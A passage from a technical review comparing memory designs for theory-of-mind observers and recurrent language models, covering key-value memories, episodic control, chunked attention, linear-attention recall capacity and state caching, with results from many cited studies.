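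The pedestrian study by Doering and colleagues used a matched comparison to separate the effect of a network's structure from the effect of extra training. Their network predicts a pedestrian's destination from explicit estimates of the pedestrian's beliefs and desires. In one test, with patterns of belief that were absent from training, it was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 41.3% for a network that had the same inputs but no training on beliefs or desires. A third network, which was trained on the same beliefs and desires but did not have to make its predictions through them, scored 43.6%. This third result shows that the extra training accounts for about 2.4 of the 10.6 percentage points gained, and the new structure for about 8.3.

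The number of runs is a smaller concern. Four runs per observer can reveal a large difference, but their average is uncertain by about half the standard deviation between runs. Nguyen and colleagues report the standard deviations but no significance tests. All the actors follow the same search procedure, so the results provide little evidence about actors that search more cleverly or change their habits.

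### Little direct follow-up

Few researchers seem to have built directly on ToMMY, and no published replication appears to exist as of December 2026. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) surveys the field and mentions ToMMY's memory in only one sentence, without assessing the results. Doering and colleagues discuss ToMnet and an earlier observer from ToMMY's research group, but not ToMMY.

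The group's later work used memory for another purpose. In *Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot Coordination*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues trained an observer to predict the actions and intentions of players in Overcooked, and used its prediction errors to measure how predictable each player is. An "episodic memory" keeps players ranging from predictable to erratic as training partners for another agent. When the memory is full, it discards the oldest player from the most crowded level of predictability. The memory stores whole players, so it can't be used to look up a past event.

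Other researchers have kept using the single vector. *ToMCAT* (2025) describes a ToMnet-style observer for teams of agents. The observer still compresses past trajectories, each 100 steps long, into a character embedding of eight numbers. A contribution to *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) re-examines the limits of this approach with the ToMnet-N network.

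*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) presents a different approach, ROTE, which represents an agent's behaviour as a computer program. ROTE predicted the actions of scripted agents and people better than all the methods it was compared with, including an LSTM trained on the agents' trajectories. A program can describe a routine compactly and exactly, but like a character embedding, it summarises what an agent usually does and need not record what happened on any one occasion.

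## What should a memory keep, and under which key?

ToMMY stores a record for every time step and never deletes one, but other designs are possible. The designer of a memory has to decide what goes into the keys and values, which events to record, what to discard when space runs out, and how to search the rest. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from translation, question answering and game playing, not from observers of other agents.

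### One vector per word

Bahdanau and colleagues developed attention because they suspected that a single vector was too small for a long sentence. The vector in their comparison already came from a recurrent network with 1,000 units, but their attention model stored 2,000 numbers for every word, or 100,000 for a 50-word sentence.

They trained both translators twice, once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50. The searching translator scored 21.5 BLEU when trained on the shorter sentences, while the single-vector translator scored 17.8 even when trained on the longer ones. In translating one long sentence about Disney, the single-vector translator began making mistakes after about 30 words and never closed the quotation marks.

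Attention made distant words easier to retrieve, but it could not supply rare words missing from the network's vocabulary. Both translators' vocabularies held only the 30,000 most frequent words of each language, and all other words were replaced with an "unknown" marker. On sentences without unknown words, the best searching translator scored 36.2, slightly ahead of Moses, a conventional translation program, at 35.6. On all sentences, it scored 28.5 and Moses scored 33.3.

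### Separate keys and values

That translator reads out the same vectors that it compares with its query. But the best label for a record often differs from the content worth retrieving. To answer "Who directed Blade Runner?", a memory must find a record that matches "directed" and "Blade Runner" and return "Ridley Scott", which does not appear in the question.

Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016), in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, therefore gave each record a key designed to match questions and a value designed to match answers. Their network first selects the records whose keys share an uncommon word with the question. It compares the question q with those keys to get softmax weights, then uses the weights to average the values into a vector o. It then forms a new query, q₂ = R₁(q + o), where R₁ is a learned matrix, and searches again, so the second search can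 use what the first one found.

They tested the network on roughly 100,000 questions about films and compared it with an older memory network that uses the same vector as key and value. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Source of the facts | Same key and value | Separate key and value |
|---|---|---|
| Database compiled by people | 78.5 | 93.9 |
| Database extracted from Wikipedia by software | 63.4 | 68.3 |
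| Wikipedia text | 69.9 | 76.2 |

For Wikipedia text, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of key and value. When each whole sentence was both key and value, the network answered 52% of a separate set of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 67% when the key was a short window of words and the value was the name in the middle of it. Adding records with the film's title as the value raised accuracy to 74%, because the title is often the answer even when the sentence doesn't mention it.

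Facts that appear only once or twice were still hard to find. When reading Wikipedia, the network answered 91% of questions asking for a film by a given writer, but only 64% of questions asking for the writer of a given film. With the hand-compiled database, it answered 97% and 95%. Miller and colleagues suggest that the text usually names a film's writer in only one or a few places, while a writer often has several films, any of which is a correct answer.

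Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) make a general case for separating keys from values in *Key-value memory in the brain*. Keys should be easy to tell apart, while values should preserve the content accurately, and one vector may not be able to do both. In a small simulation, they gave each record a random two-number key and a random two-number value, and assigned it to one of three classes. The memory received a record's key as the query and had to return the vector for that record's class, which was (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1). Training moved the values to these three vectors and spread the keys out in a different pattern that made the classes easier to separate.

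The values would make poor keys here because the memory could not distinguish the two classes. The simulation measures similarity by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, so the query (0, 1) scores 1 against both the key (0, 1) and the key (1, 1).

An observer faces the same difficulty when two moments look alike but lead to different behaviour. Suppose an actor enters the same room 100 times and turns back once, because a ball has moved. The key for that visit must reflect the moved ball strongly enough to be distinguishable from the other 99 keys. Gershman and colleagues describe a possible parallel in birds that hide food. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, showed a distinct pattern of activity for each of more than 100 hiding places, even when a bird hid food at the same location several times. They call the link between such findings and key-value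 memory speculative.

### What to write and what to discard

*Learning to Remember Rare Events* (Kaiser, Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a memory that has a fixed number of slots and can be attached to many kinds of network. Each slot holds a key, a value and an age. The key is a unit-length vector taken from inside the network as it processes an example. The value is the correct answer for that example, such as a class or a word.

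For a query q, the memory returns the value of the record whose key k₁ has the highest cosine with q. When the network learns the correct answer v, it updates the memory in one of two ways:

- If the nearest record already has the value v, the network merges the query into that record's key, which becomes (q + k₁) / |q + k₁|, and resets its age to zero.
- If the nearest record has a different value, the network writes a new record with key q and value v over one of the oldest slots.

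The age of every other record then goes up by one. A separate loss trains the network to produce queries that find the right record:

loss = max( 0, q · k_b − q · k_p + 0.1 )

Here k_p is the nearest key with the correct value and k_b is the nearest key with a wrong one. If their cosines with the query are 0.80 and 0.75, the loss is 0.05. The loss falls to zero once the correct key's cosine is at least 0.1 higher. This gives the search a direct training signal, which ToMMY's search lacks.

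Kaiser and colleagues tested the memory on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. After seeing one drawing of each of 20 unfamiliar characters, a simple image network with the memory recognised new drawings of them 95.0% of the time. The best earlier system in their comparison scored 93.8%.

The gain was much larger in an artificial task with many rare facts. The network had to find a number in a string of letters and replace it with another number according to a fixed but random rule. It had about 16,000 numbers to learn from 40,000 training examples, so it saw each number only two or three times on average. The memory raised the share of perfect answers from 12% to 71%.

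In English-to-German translation, adding the memory barely changed the average BLEU score, from 23.25 to 23.29. But it let the model correctly translate the rare name "Dostoevsky" as "Dostojewski", which the model had left in its English spelling without the memory. Kaiser and colleagues then added every second test sentence and its translation to the memory, without changing the network's weights. The score on the remaining sentences rose from 23.16 to 23.60. The sentences came from continuous texts, so names and phrases in one were likely to recur in the next.

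The merging rule can protect rare events by saving space. If an actor repeats a habit 1,000 times and the memory merges all the repetitions into one record, 999 slots remain free for other events.

Discarding by age works against rare events, because age here means time since a record was last written or last gave the right answer. Records of common events stay young, while an unused record survives for roughly as many new writes as there are slots, at most. With 1,000 slots and a new record at one update in ten, that is about 10,000 updates. An event that recurs every 500 updates will usually keep its place, but one that recurs every 20,000 will usually lose it. The rule is safe only when the memory is large compared with the gaps between rare events. (The artificial task used half a million slots.)

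Merging can lose rare events. Each merge gives the new query as much weight as the old key, so after ten merges the first event contributes only about a thousandth of the key. This does little harm if the events were alike. But if the value records only that the actor took the red ball, the one time the actor walked past three nearer balls to reach it may disappear into the record of an ordinary pick-up.

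A simpler way to save space is to store a random sample of events. *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning* (de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a model that sorts texts into 33 classes. Storing 10% of the training examples instead of all of them reduced average accuracy only from 70.6% to 67.6%. In preliminary tests, random choice also worked better than storing the examples the model predicted least well.

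Those results are reassuring for common classes but not for rare events. With 575,000 training examples, a random tenth contains many examples of each class. An event that happened once has a 10% chance of entering such a memory, and it would have to happen 22 times to have a 90% chance of leaving at least one record. The tests measured average accuracy, so they don't show whether surprise is a good way to choose which one-time events to keep.

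### Values that record what happened next

Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, built an Atari-playing agent that remembers how well each move turned out. The agent, NEC, has a separate memory for every action it can take. The key is a vector that a convolutional network computes from the screen. The value estimates the return, meaning the total future reward with later rewards discounted:

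Q = r₀ + γ · r₁ + … + γ⁹⁹ · r₉₉ + γ¹⁰⁰ · (best estimate for the situation 100 steps later)

Here r₀ is the reward for the move itself, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is 0.99. The first 100 terms are rewards the agent received, and the last comes from its memories. To choose a move, NEC finds the 50 nearest keys in each action's memory and averages their values, weighting each in proportion to 1/(d² + 0.001), where d is the key's distance from the query. It usually picks the action with the highest average.

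NEC learned quickly because it could use a successful experience as soon as the experience was stored in memory, while conventional agents had to adjust their weights over many steps. After 10 million frames, its median score over 57 games was 55% of human level, compared with 22% for the best of the five conventional agents. By 40 million frames, or 185 hours of play, one of those agents had overtaken it, scoring 89% to NEC's 83%.

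NEC also made better use of rare, large rewards. The conventional agents limited all rewards to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable, so a large reward counted no more than a small one. NEC didn't need this limit. In Ms. Pac-Man, it sought out the items that make enemies vulnerable and then attacked the enemies for large rewards, while the conventional agents mostly collected small rewards.

Its method of reading is less favourable to an isolated event. Suppose the only relevant record lies at distance 1 from the query and the other 49 neighbours lie at distance 2. The relevant record then gets 7.5% of the weight. Pritzel and colleagues chose this formula so that the agent would not rely on a single record when all of them are far away. Averaging makes the estimate more robust, but it can leave the one relevant event with little influence on the result.

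When a memory is full, NEC overwrites the record that has gone longest without appearing among a query's neighbours. This again puts records of unusual situations at a disadvantage, because ordinary queries seldom come near them.

A return is also a narrow value to store, because the agent can use it to judge how good a move was but not to identify which object was on the screen. An observer could store a map of the squares an actor visited after each moment, which would help it predict which squares the actor will visit in the future. The observer might still need another value to predict whether the actor will pick something up.

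### Keys that go out of date

NEC's keys improve with training. An earlier agent with a similar memory, called MFEC, used fixed random combinations of pixels as keys. After 10 million frames, its median score was 45.4%, compared with 54.6% for NEC. Pritzel and colleagues explain that random combinations can't give extra weight to the few pixels that determine whether a move is good.

However, learned keys can go out of date. If an encoder writes a key in January and has changed by June, a June query may not resemble the January key even when the two situations are identical, so the search can miss a record that is still stored. The query will tend to resemble recently written keys, because nearly the same encoder produced them. A memory can therefore favour recent events even though its reading formula does not depend on age.

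De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained a model on five text collections, one after another. Without a memory, its final accuracy averaged 18% across the five, because each new collection overwrote what it had learned from the previous ones. With a memory, the model found the 32 stored examples most similar to each test text, trained on them briefly, answered, and then undid the changes. It also retrained on 100 random stored examples after every 10,000 new ones. Together, these methods raised accuracy to 71%, close to the 74% of a model trained on all the collections mixed together.

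To keep old records retrievable, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues computed the keys with a separate copy of BERT, a pretrained language model, and froze its weights. When they let the key network keep learning, the model did only slightly better than one that retrieved examples at random. Random retrieval scored 58%, about the same as periodic retraining without any search, so the benefit of searching depended on stable keys.

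A frozen network cannot learn which differences matter for the task. For example, one such network failed to connect a question about the name of Bohemond's nephew with a stored question about Leopold's nephew. Alternatively, a system can keep the original trajectories and recompute every key whenever the encoder changes, but the amount of computation grows with the history. Merging, as in Kaiser and colleagues' memory, updates only the keys of records in use, so the keys of rare events become the most outdated. Keys do not become outdated for an observer whose weights stay fixed after training.

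### Searching in two stages

Comparing every query with every record takes a lot of computation when the history is long. *Towards mental time travel* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reduces this computation with a memory called HCAM, which divides the past into chunks of consecutive steps. Each chunk's key is the average of its steps, and its value is the whole sequence. HCAM compares the query with the chunk keys, selects the k best matches, and uses ordinary attention within each selected chunk. It then adds up the results, weighting each by how well its chunk's key matched the query.

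With N chunks of C steps and the best k chunks selected, this takes about N + k·C comparisons per query instead of N·C. For 500 episodes of 50 steps, with one chunk per episode and k = 8, that is 900 comparisons instead of 25,000.

HCAM also recalled more than memories that search every step. Lampinen and colleagues compared it with an LSTM and with TransformerXL, a transformer that searches individual steps within a limited window. In one test, an agent watches up to eight dancers perform in turn and then has to go to the one who did a particular dance. Each dance lasts 16 steps, and no single step identifies it, so the agent has to recall a sequence. Another test involves objects hidden in boxes, and in a third the agent is asked for an object by a name it learned several episodes earlier.

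| Test | HCAM | TransformerXL | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight dances, short pauses | 98% | 66% | 25% |
| Eight dances, long pauses | 97% | 49% | 30% |
| Hidden objects, long delays | 92% | 46% | 35% |
| Word learned four episodes earlier | 83% | 49% | 20% |

When the pauses were short, the entire dance performance fit in TransformerXL's window, but the model still often failed despite having access to every step. Selecting a few chunks keeps the many irrelevant steps in the other chunks out of the search.

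Averaging a chunk's steps to form its key brings back some dilution. A one-step event makes up only 1/32 of the key of a 32-step chunk, and if that key doesn't match the query, the search skips the chunk. But this dilution depends on the chunk's length, not the history's. Lampinen and colleagues call averaging a "relatively naïve" way to summarise a chunk and suggest learning the summaries instead.

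The agents also needed an extra training task to store the right details. At every step, they reconstructed the image and words they had just received. Rewards alone did not teach them what to store, because the reward for remembering an object came long after they had seen it. Reconstruction trains the encoder to retain details before it is clear which will matter, and this could help an observer with rare events too. For a similar reason, Lampinen and colleagues caution that deleting rarely used memories can remove knowledge whose value was not obvious when the agent stored it.

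### Fast weights instead of records

An observer can also give its summary of the past more influence without keeping any records. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, did this in Trait-ToM, a predecessor of ToMMY from the same research group. Like ToMnet, Trait-ToM compresses an actor's past episodes into a character embedding. But it uses the embedding to generate the weights of two layers in its prediction network:

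W_l = σ( A · [e_char, c_l] + a )

Here W_l contains the weights of layer l, c_l is a label for the layer, A and a are learned, and σ is a nonlinear function. A similar formula generates the layer's constants. Researchers call these fast weights because they change with each actor, while ordinary weights stay the same after training. The embedding can thus change how the network processes the current situation, instead of being just another input.

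Trait-ToM and ToMnet had about the same number of trained weights, so size does not explain the difference in their results. There were 32 types of actor, which differed in favourite colour, field of view and way of searching. After training on a mixed population, Trait-ToM identified the current intention of actors that search by guessing and checking 82% of the time, compared with 76% for ToMnet. It predicted their actions only about one point better, which is less than the variation between runs. When the observer met one type of actor at a time in training, the size of Trait-ToM's advantage depended on the order of the types. With one order, Trait-ToM identified the intention of actors that search at random 47% of the time and ToMnet 37%, but with the other order the figures were 56% and 53%.

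Trait-ToM computes its fast weights entirely from the character embedding, which is an average over past episodes. Nguyen and colleagues describe these weights as "higher in capacity" than ToMnet's vector, and they do contain more numbers, but they can't restore anything that the averaging removed. Telling the 32 types apart takes only 5 bits, which suggests that Trait-ToM did better because it used the information more effectively, not because it remembered more of the past.

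Weights can in principle contain traces of separate events. Gershman and colleagues point out that the weights of an ordinary linear layer are the sum of its starting weights and one term for each training example, with the input acting as a key and the error signal as a value. They trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then T-shirts from trousers. Accuracy on the digits fell from about 99% to 9%, but recovered without retraining when they amplified the terms from the digit examples. An observer would need separate records to identify those terms, because the finished weights contain only the total.

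### Which choices help with rare events?

The table lists the options by design choice. The most promising combination for an observer is to store detailed sequences as values, give unusual events distinctive keys, and save space by merging only events that are alike in every way that might matter later.

| Choice | Option | Example | Effect on rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Same vector as the value | Bahdanau and colleagues | Can make similar events hard to tell apart |
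| Key | Separate and learned | Key-value memory networks, NEC | Helps if training includes cases that require telling them apart |
| Key | From a frozen network | De Masson d'Autume and colleagues | Keeps old records within reach, but can't learn which details matter |
| Value | A correct answer or a return | Kaiser and colleagues, NEC | Helps with one kind of question |
| Value | A sequence of steps | HCAM | Keeps details for questions that nobody foresaw |
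| Writing | Everything | ToMMY, HCAM | Helps, at a growing cost |
| Writing | A random sample | De Masson d'Autume and colleagues | Misses most one-time events if the sample is small |
| Writing | Merge events with the same answer | Kaiser and colleagues | Frees space, but can absorb an unusual event |
| Discarding | The record unused for longest | Kaiser and colleagues, NEC | Harms rare events once the memory is full |
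| Reading | The nearest record only | Kaiser and colleagues | Avoids dilution, but fails if the wrong key is nearest |
| Reading | An average of 50 neighbours | NEC | Can drown out a single relevant record |
| Reading | Chunks first, then steps | HCAM | Reduces interference if the right chunk's key matches |
| No records | Fast weights from an average | Trait-ToM | Doesn't recover what the average has lost |

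## Do modern recurrent models still have the problem, and does storing past states fix it?

Today's recurrent language models can store far more about the past than ToMnet's eight numbers can, but they still lose details from long texts. Their state can fill up, and ordinary training often leaves much of it unused. Storing earlier states lets the memory grow with the text, and in 2026 experiments this recovered part of what the models had lost.

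### A whole memory in one matrix

Many of these models keep their state as a matrix S, a rectangular grid of numbers, and use it as a key-value memory without separate records. Researchers call the simplest version linear attention. To store a value v under a key k, it adds v · kᵀ, a grid that contains every product of a number in v and a number in k. To read, it multiplies the matrix by a query q:

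S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t · k_tᵀ

o = S · q = Σᵢ (kᵢ · q) · vᵢ

The last step works because (v · kᵀ) · q is v multiplied by the single number k · q. Every stored value therefore comes back at once, weighted by how much its key overlaps with the query. If the keys have length one and the query equals the key k_j, the result is

o = v_j + Σ_{i≠j} (kᵢ · k_j) · vᵢ

The first term is the value the model wants, and the sum is interference from everything else in the memory.

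Suppose an actor took the red ball in one room and the blue ball in another, and the keys for the two rooms overlap by 0.6. If red is 1 and blue is −1, the key for the red room returns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 instead of 1. Ordinary attention has much less of this interference because it exponentiates the overlaps. At a temperature of 0.1, a record with a cosine of 0.6 gets less than 2% of the weight of a perfect match. But the exponential also makes it impossible to add up the records in advance, so ordinary attention has to keep them all.

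A model called DeltaNet reduces interference by checking what the memory already returns for the new key and writing only the difference. Dutta (2026), in *CARVE*, describes this as error correction:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t · (v_t − S_{t−1} · k_t) · k_tᵀ

Here β_t controls the strength of the correction. In the example, the memory already returns 0.6 for the blue room before anything has happened there, so a full correction to −1 is −1.6. The red room then returns only 1 − 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.04, so the older event is almost lost. This rule suits facts that change, such as where an object lies, because a new value replaces the old one under the same key. However, it risks erasing an old event whose key resembles many later keys.

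Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the old state by a forget gate at every step, which brings back the decay of older recurrent networks. In most models of this family, the gates depend only on the incoming token, so they erase without regard to what the state contains. Dutta's CARVE computes its gates partly from the state. With 1.3 billion weights, it lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 15.90 to 15.72, or about 1%.

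### How many events fit

A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. A matrix with keys of length 64 can therefore return at most 64 arbitrary values without any interference. (If the values also have to be perpendicular to one another, the limit is the shorter of the key length and the value length.)

Trained models can exceed this limit because they only have to pick the right value from a known list. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained small models to read random key-value pairs and then supply the value for each key. With 1,024 numbers in the state, linear attention and DeltaNet recalled about 32 pairs. Capacity grew in proportion to the size of the state, by about one pair for every 32 numbers, while the number of trained weights made little difference. At this rate, a 64 by 64 matrix would hold about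 128 pairs, twice the exact limit.

A rough calculation shows why capacity depends on the size of the whole matrix. Suppose the keys and values are random vectors of length one, and the model compares what it reads with every value on the list. The right value scores about 1. Interference adds a random error to every score, with a typical size of √(n/E) for n stored pairs and E numbers in the matrix. At one pair per 32 numbers, the typical error is 0.18 and the best of 4,095 wrong values scores about 0.65, so the right one usually scores higher. At one pair per 16 numbers, the best wrong value scores about 0.91 and mistakes become common. The same calculation predicts that with four times as many values to choose from, each pair needs about 38 numbers instead of 32, close to the 36 that Lindqvist and Orvieto measured.

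Picking one of 4,096 values takes 12 bits, so these models stored less than 0.4 bits per number, far below the counting bound of 32.

Lindqvist and Orvieto used the measured rate to predict that one layer of a language model with about 340 million weights could recall roughly 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers of that size on 4,096 pairs spread over 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 and linear attention 3,018. A ToMMY-style memory with 500 episodes holds 25,000 records. If those records were as unpredictable as these pairs, a matrix state would need about 900,000 numbers to hold them.

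Models with states of the same size sometimes retained different amounts. When single layers had to copy 4,096 random tokens, linear attention got 91% right, while Kimi Delta Attention, a newer design with a separate forget gate for each channel, got 49%. After training, the gates in many of its channels still did not stay near one. Designs with the delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, whereas plain linear attention was slightly more accurate on the first 16.

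### The copying experiments of 2024

Much of the concern about recurrent language models comes from experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, who compared them with transformers on tasks that require exact recall. In one experiment, they trained models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on longer strings. An LSTM and the recurrent model Mamba learned to copy the short strings perfectly but failed on strings only slightly longer. The best transformer remained nearly perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

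The transformer had learned a procedure that works on strings of any length. It finds where the last few tokens occurred in the original string and copies the token that came next. When Jelassi and colleagues inserted repeated sequences of five or more tokens, accuracy fell because the same few tokens now occurred in two places.

They also tested language models trained by other researchers. Each model read a phone book and had to give one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million weights did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. When asked to copy ordinary text with its words shuffled, the largest Mamba model could not reproduce any 300-token string. It did better on unshuffled text, which is more predictable and so takes less memory to store. Yet the Mamba models generally predicted ordinary text slightly better than transformers of the same size, so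 the usual average score did not reveal the weakness.

In another test, the models had to find a short sequence in a string and output what followed it. Recurrent models were perfect at every length tested when they were given the sequence before the string, but when they were given it afterward, they did poorly on strings longer than those in training.

### A shortage of room or of training?

The largest Mamba models failed to copy strings that should have fitted in their state. Jelassi and colleagues suggested that the transformer's design makes copying easier to learn. Later work has given more weight to this explanation.

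*Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) reports more than 3,000 training runs on recall and copying. Transformers learned to recall pairs at a wide range of learning rates (how far each training step changes the weights). Mamba scored near zero at most rates and almost perfect at a few. Earlier comparisons had tried only a handful of rates, so they could easily have missed the ones that worked. With careful tuning, Mamba recalled pairs from sequences much longer than the width of the network.

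For long histories, what a model can represent matters more than Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude. They attribute the difference between recurrent models and transformers mainly to how well each trains, and much less to what each can represent. But their own recurrent models improved with width, which gives them a larger state, and some narrow ones still fell behind transformers after tuning.

*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) reports a clearer case of a training failure. The models read four key-value pairs, then distracting tokens, then a question about one pair. Four pairs should fit easily in the recurrent models' state of 1,024 numbers. Yet several recurrent designs did no better than chance, even with only 64 tokens in total, while a transformer answered every question correctly.

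When Boesch and Wee then varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, the same model's accuracy rose from 2% to 100%. Seven of ten training runs succeeded with this method, compared with one of ten without it. For sequences of 512 tokens, all six runs failed when the distance increased on a fixed schedule, and all six succeeded when it increased only while accuracy stayed high.

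They also found that adding a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, raised recall of 32 pairs from 52% to 98% in a gated version of DeltaNet. The convolution doesn't enlarge the model's state, but it helps the model join a value to the key just before it. With a higher learning rate, recall was 87% without the convolution and nearly 100% with it. These were tiny models on artificial tasks, but the results show that a recurrent model can fail at recall even when most of its memory is free.

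*Constant-Memory Recall* (Larson, 2026) reports another success with a small state. A DeltaNet variant with two 64 by 64 matrices learned 32 new pairs per sequence and picked the right value 99.95% of the time. Accuracy hardly changed when Larson added filler that extended the text to 1,798 tokens. The filler contained no new pairs, so this tests whether the model retains old records over a longer text, but not whether it retains them as new ones are added. The transformer in the same study never learned the task, even after further tuning, so the result does not show that the matrix is more efficient than attention.

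### What ordinary language training teaches

Ordinary text gives a model little practice in exact recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto looked for tokens that complete a rare pair of tokens already seen in the same text, such as the second half of an unusual name. Only 1.7% of tokens did so. On these, the losses of four recurrent models were 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than a transformer's. On the rest, they differed from the transformer's by at most 0.04 nats.

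The gap grew with distance. When a rare token appeared for the second time, after the same preceding token and at least 512 tokens after its first appearance, the recurrent models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than the transformer's. When the preceding token was different, the gap was at most 0.20 nats. The transformer's main advantage was therefore its ability to use an exact cue to retrieve a distant token.

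Copying tests showed that the pretrained DeltaNet model left much of its state's capacity unused. It predicted 56% of the tokens in the second copy of a 2,048-token passage, compared with 95% for the transformer. With 4,096 tokens, it did about as well as if it had never seen the first copy. After further training on copying, it predicted 99.8% correctly with a state of the same size. But this training badly damaged its general ability, reducing its accuracy on ordinary text from 49% to 22%.

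Two gentler changes to the last fifth of training worked better. One repeated some sentences later in the same text. The other multiplied a token's weight by up to five if the model predicted it much better with the full text than with only the most recent part. Together, they raised the recurrent models' accuracy at extracting facts from documents by 18.5 points on average, but made their predictions of ordinary text somewhat worse. Kimi Delta Attention, trained this way from the start, reached 48.9%, close to the 52.1% of a transformer with standard training. However, the transformer also benefited from the new method.

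An observer could use the second change to give rare events more weight without anyone having to list them beforehand. It would compare each prediction made from the full history with one made from recent behaviour alone, and give more weight to the predictions that the full history improves. But this gives no extra weight to an old event that the observer has not yet begun to use.

These results explain most of the dispute. The language models were trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, and a single layer could learn to recall thousands of pairs, so training was the main obstacle at that length. Training was also the main obstacle for the RWKV-7 network that lost most of its uncued records even though its state had room for them. But the state's capacity is fixed, so a growing history will eventually exceed it however well the model is trained.

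### Thinking longer cannot restore a lost detail

Language models often solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain of thought. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025) proved in *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)* that chain of thought cannot overcome the limit on retrieval. If a recurrent model's memory grows more slowly than the text, the model cannot reliably find the token at a given position or the token that followed a given one once the text is long enough, however many steps it writes.

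Everything the model writes after reading the text comes from its final state and the question. The extra steps therefore add no information about the text, and the bound on random access codes still applies. An observer that has forgotten where a ball used to be can't work it out by reasoning longer, unless other evidence about its position remains.

Retrieval can also be necessary in problems that don't appear to involve memory. Wen and colleagues considered a task in which a model reads a list of connections between points and decides whether the resulting network is a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two points. In their example, there are two hubs, and each of the other points is connected to one of them. The last connection joins two of these other points, which completes a tree if they belong to different hubs and creates a loop if they belong to the same one. Since the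 last connection could join any two of these points, the model has to remember the hub of every point until then.

The limit disappears if the recurrent model can search its own input for a text pattern and read the result, or if it has a single attention layer at the end. Wen and colleagues proved that either addition, combined with chain of thought, lets a small recurrent model perform any computation whose number of steps grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a solution. Both additions also require access to the entire text, so the system's total memory is no longer fixed.

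Wen and colleagues also compared three language models of similar size on questions that required two paragraphs from Wikipedia. They chose 350 questions that all three models could answer from the two paragraphs alone, then added up to six irrelevant paragraphs. When the paragraphs were in random order, the recurrent model's accuracy fell furthest, while a version with four attention layers did much better. When the two useful paragraphs always came last, all three models stayed accurate. The recurrent model could evidently handle more text but had trouble finding the useful paragraphs in it.

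### Keeping the state of every segment

A recurrent model can also store some of its earlier states. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Caching*, cut the text into segments and keep the final state of each one. For each new token, the model sends the same query to all the stored states and the current one, then combines the answers:

y = Σᵢ γᵢ · Mᵢ(q)

Here Mᵢ(q) is what the state of segment i returns for the query q. The weight γᵢ depends on how well the current token matches the average of the tokens in that segment, and a softmax makes the weights add up to one. If most of the weight falls on one segment, events in the others interfere little.

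These weights are essential when the states are matrices. Without them, the answers simply add up:

M₁ · q + M₂ · q + … + M_N · q = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_N) · q

The weights change with each token, so every token needs a different combination of the matrices. With fixed weights, the model could add the matrices together in advance and keep only the total, which would bring back the interference of a single fixed-size matrix.

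The opposite extreme is to make each segment one token long. Each state then contains a single record, and the softmax weights it by how well it matches the current token, as in ordinary attention. Behrouz and colleagues show that a simple version, in which each state is a vector, is equivalent to softmax attention with an additional gate on its output.

Segment length therefore determines how close the model is to a recurrent model or a transformer. If keys and values have 64 numbers each, a matrix state has 4,096 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 32 tokens. The stored states then take up an eighth of the space attention would need when segments are 256 tokens long, but more space than attention when segments are shorter than 32 tokens.

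Behrouz and colleagues tested the method on Titans, whose state is a small neural network that keeps learning as the model processes text, and on a simpler relative called Deep Linear Attention. The models had to find one item hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens. The item was a passkey, a number, or a long random identifier, the hardest of the three to recall. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

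| Model | Passkey | Number | Random identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 79.8 | 94.2 | 40.8 |
| Titans | 100 | 75.4 | 21.2 |
| Titans with stored states | 100 | 88.2 | 32.2 |
| Deep Linear Attention | 44.0 | 28.2 | 4.0 |
| Deep Linear Attention with stored states | 82.4 | 54.8 | 18.2 |

On the hardest task, storing states closed a little more than half of the gap between Titans and the transformer. At 4,000 tokens, Titans with stored states beat the transformer, 89.4% to 78.0%. These were all small research models, so the transformer's scores don't show the best that attention can do.

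Most of the benefit came from choosing the right segments. On a set of tasks that require finding facts in documents, Titans averaged 31.8% without stored states and 40.5% with them, close to the transformer's 41.0%. When Behrouz and colleagues removed the weights and added up the answers, the average fell to 32.4%. It was only 33.0% when the weights did not depend on what the segments contained.

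They also tried segments of very unequal length, with the oldest tokens in the longest ones. This keeps the number of states small, but it can force one state to summarise 8,000 tokens. Titans then retrieved only 24.2% of the random identifiers. This would be a poor choice for an observer that has to recall a particular event from long ago.

Even with equal segments, a rare event can be hard to find. It may occupy only one of the 256 tokens whose average determines the segment's weight, so its effect is diluted, as in HCAM's chunks. The segment's state may also have lost the event before the model stored that state.

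### Snapshots of a running memory

In *MARCH*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) run a Gated DeltaNet over the whole text and save a copy of its state every 512 tokens. They don't divide the memory into separate segments, so each snapshot covers everything up to that point. A snapshot taken soon after an event preserves the event before it fades from the running state.

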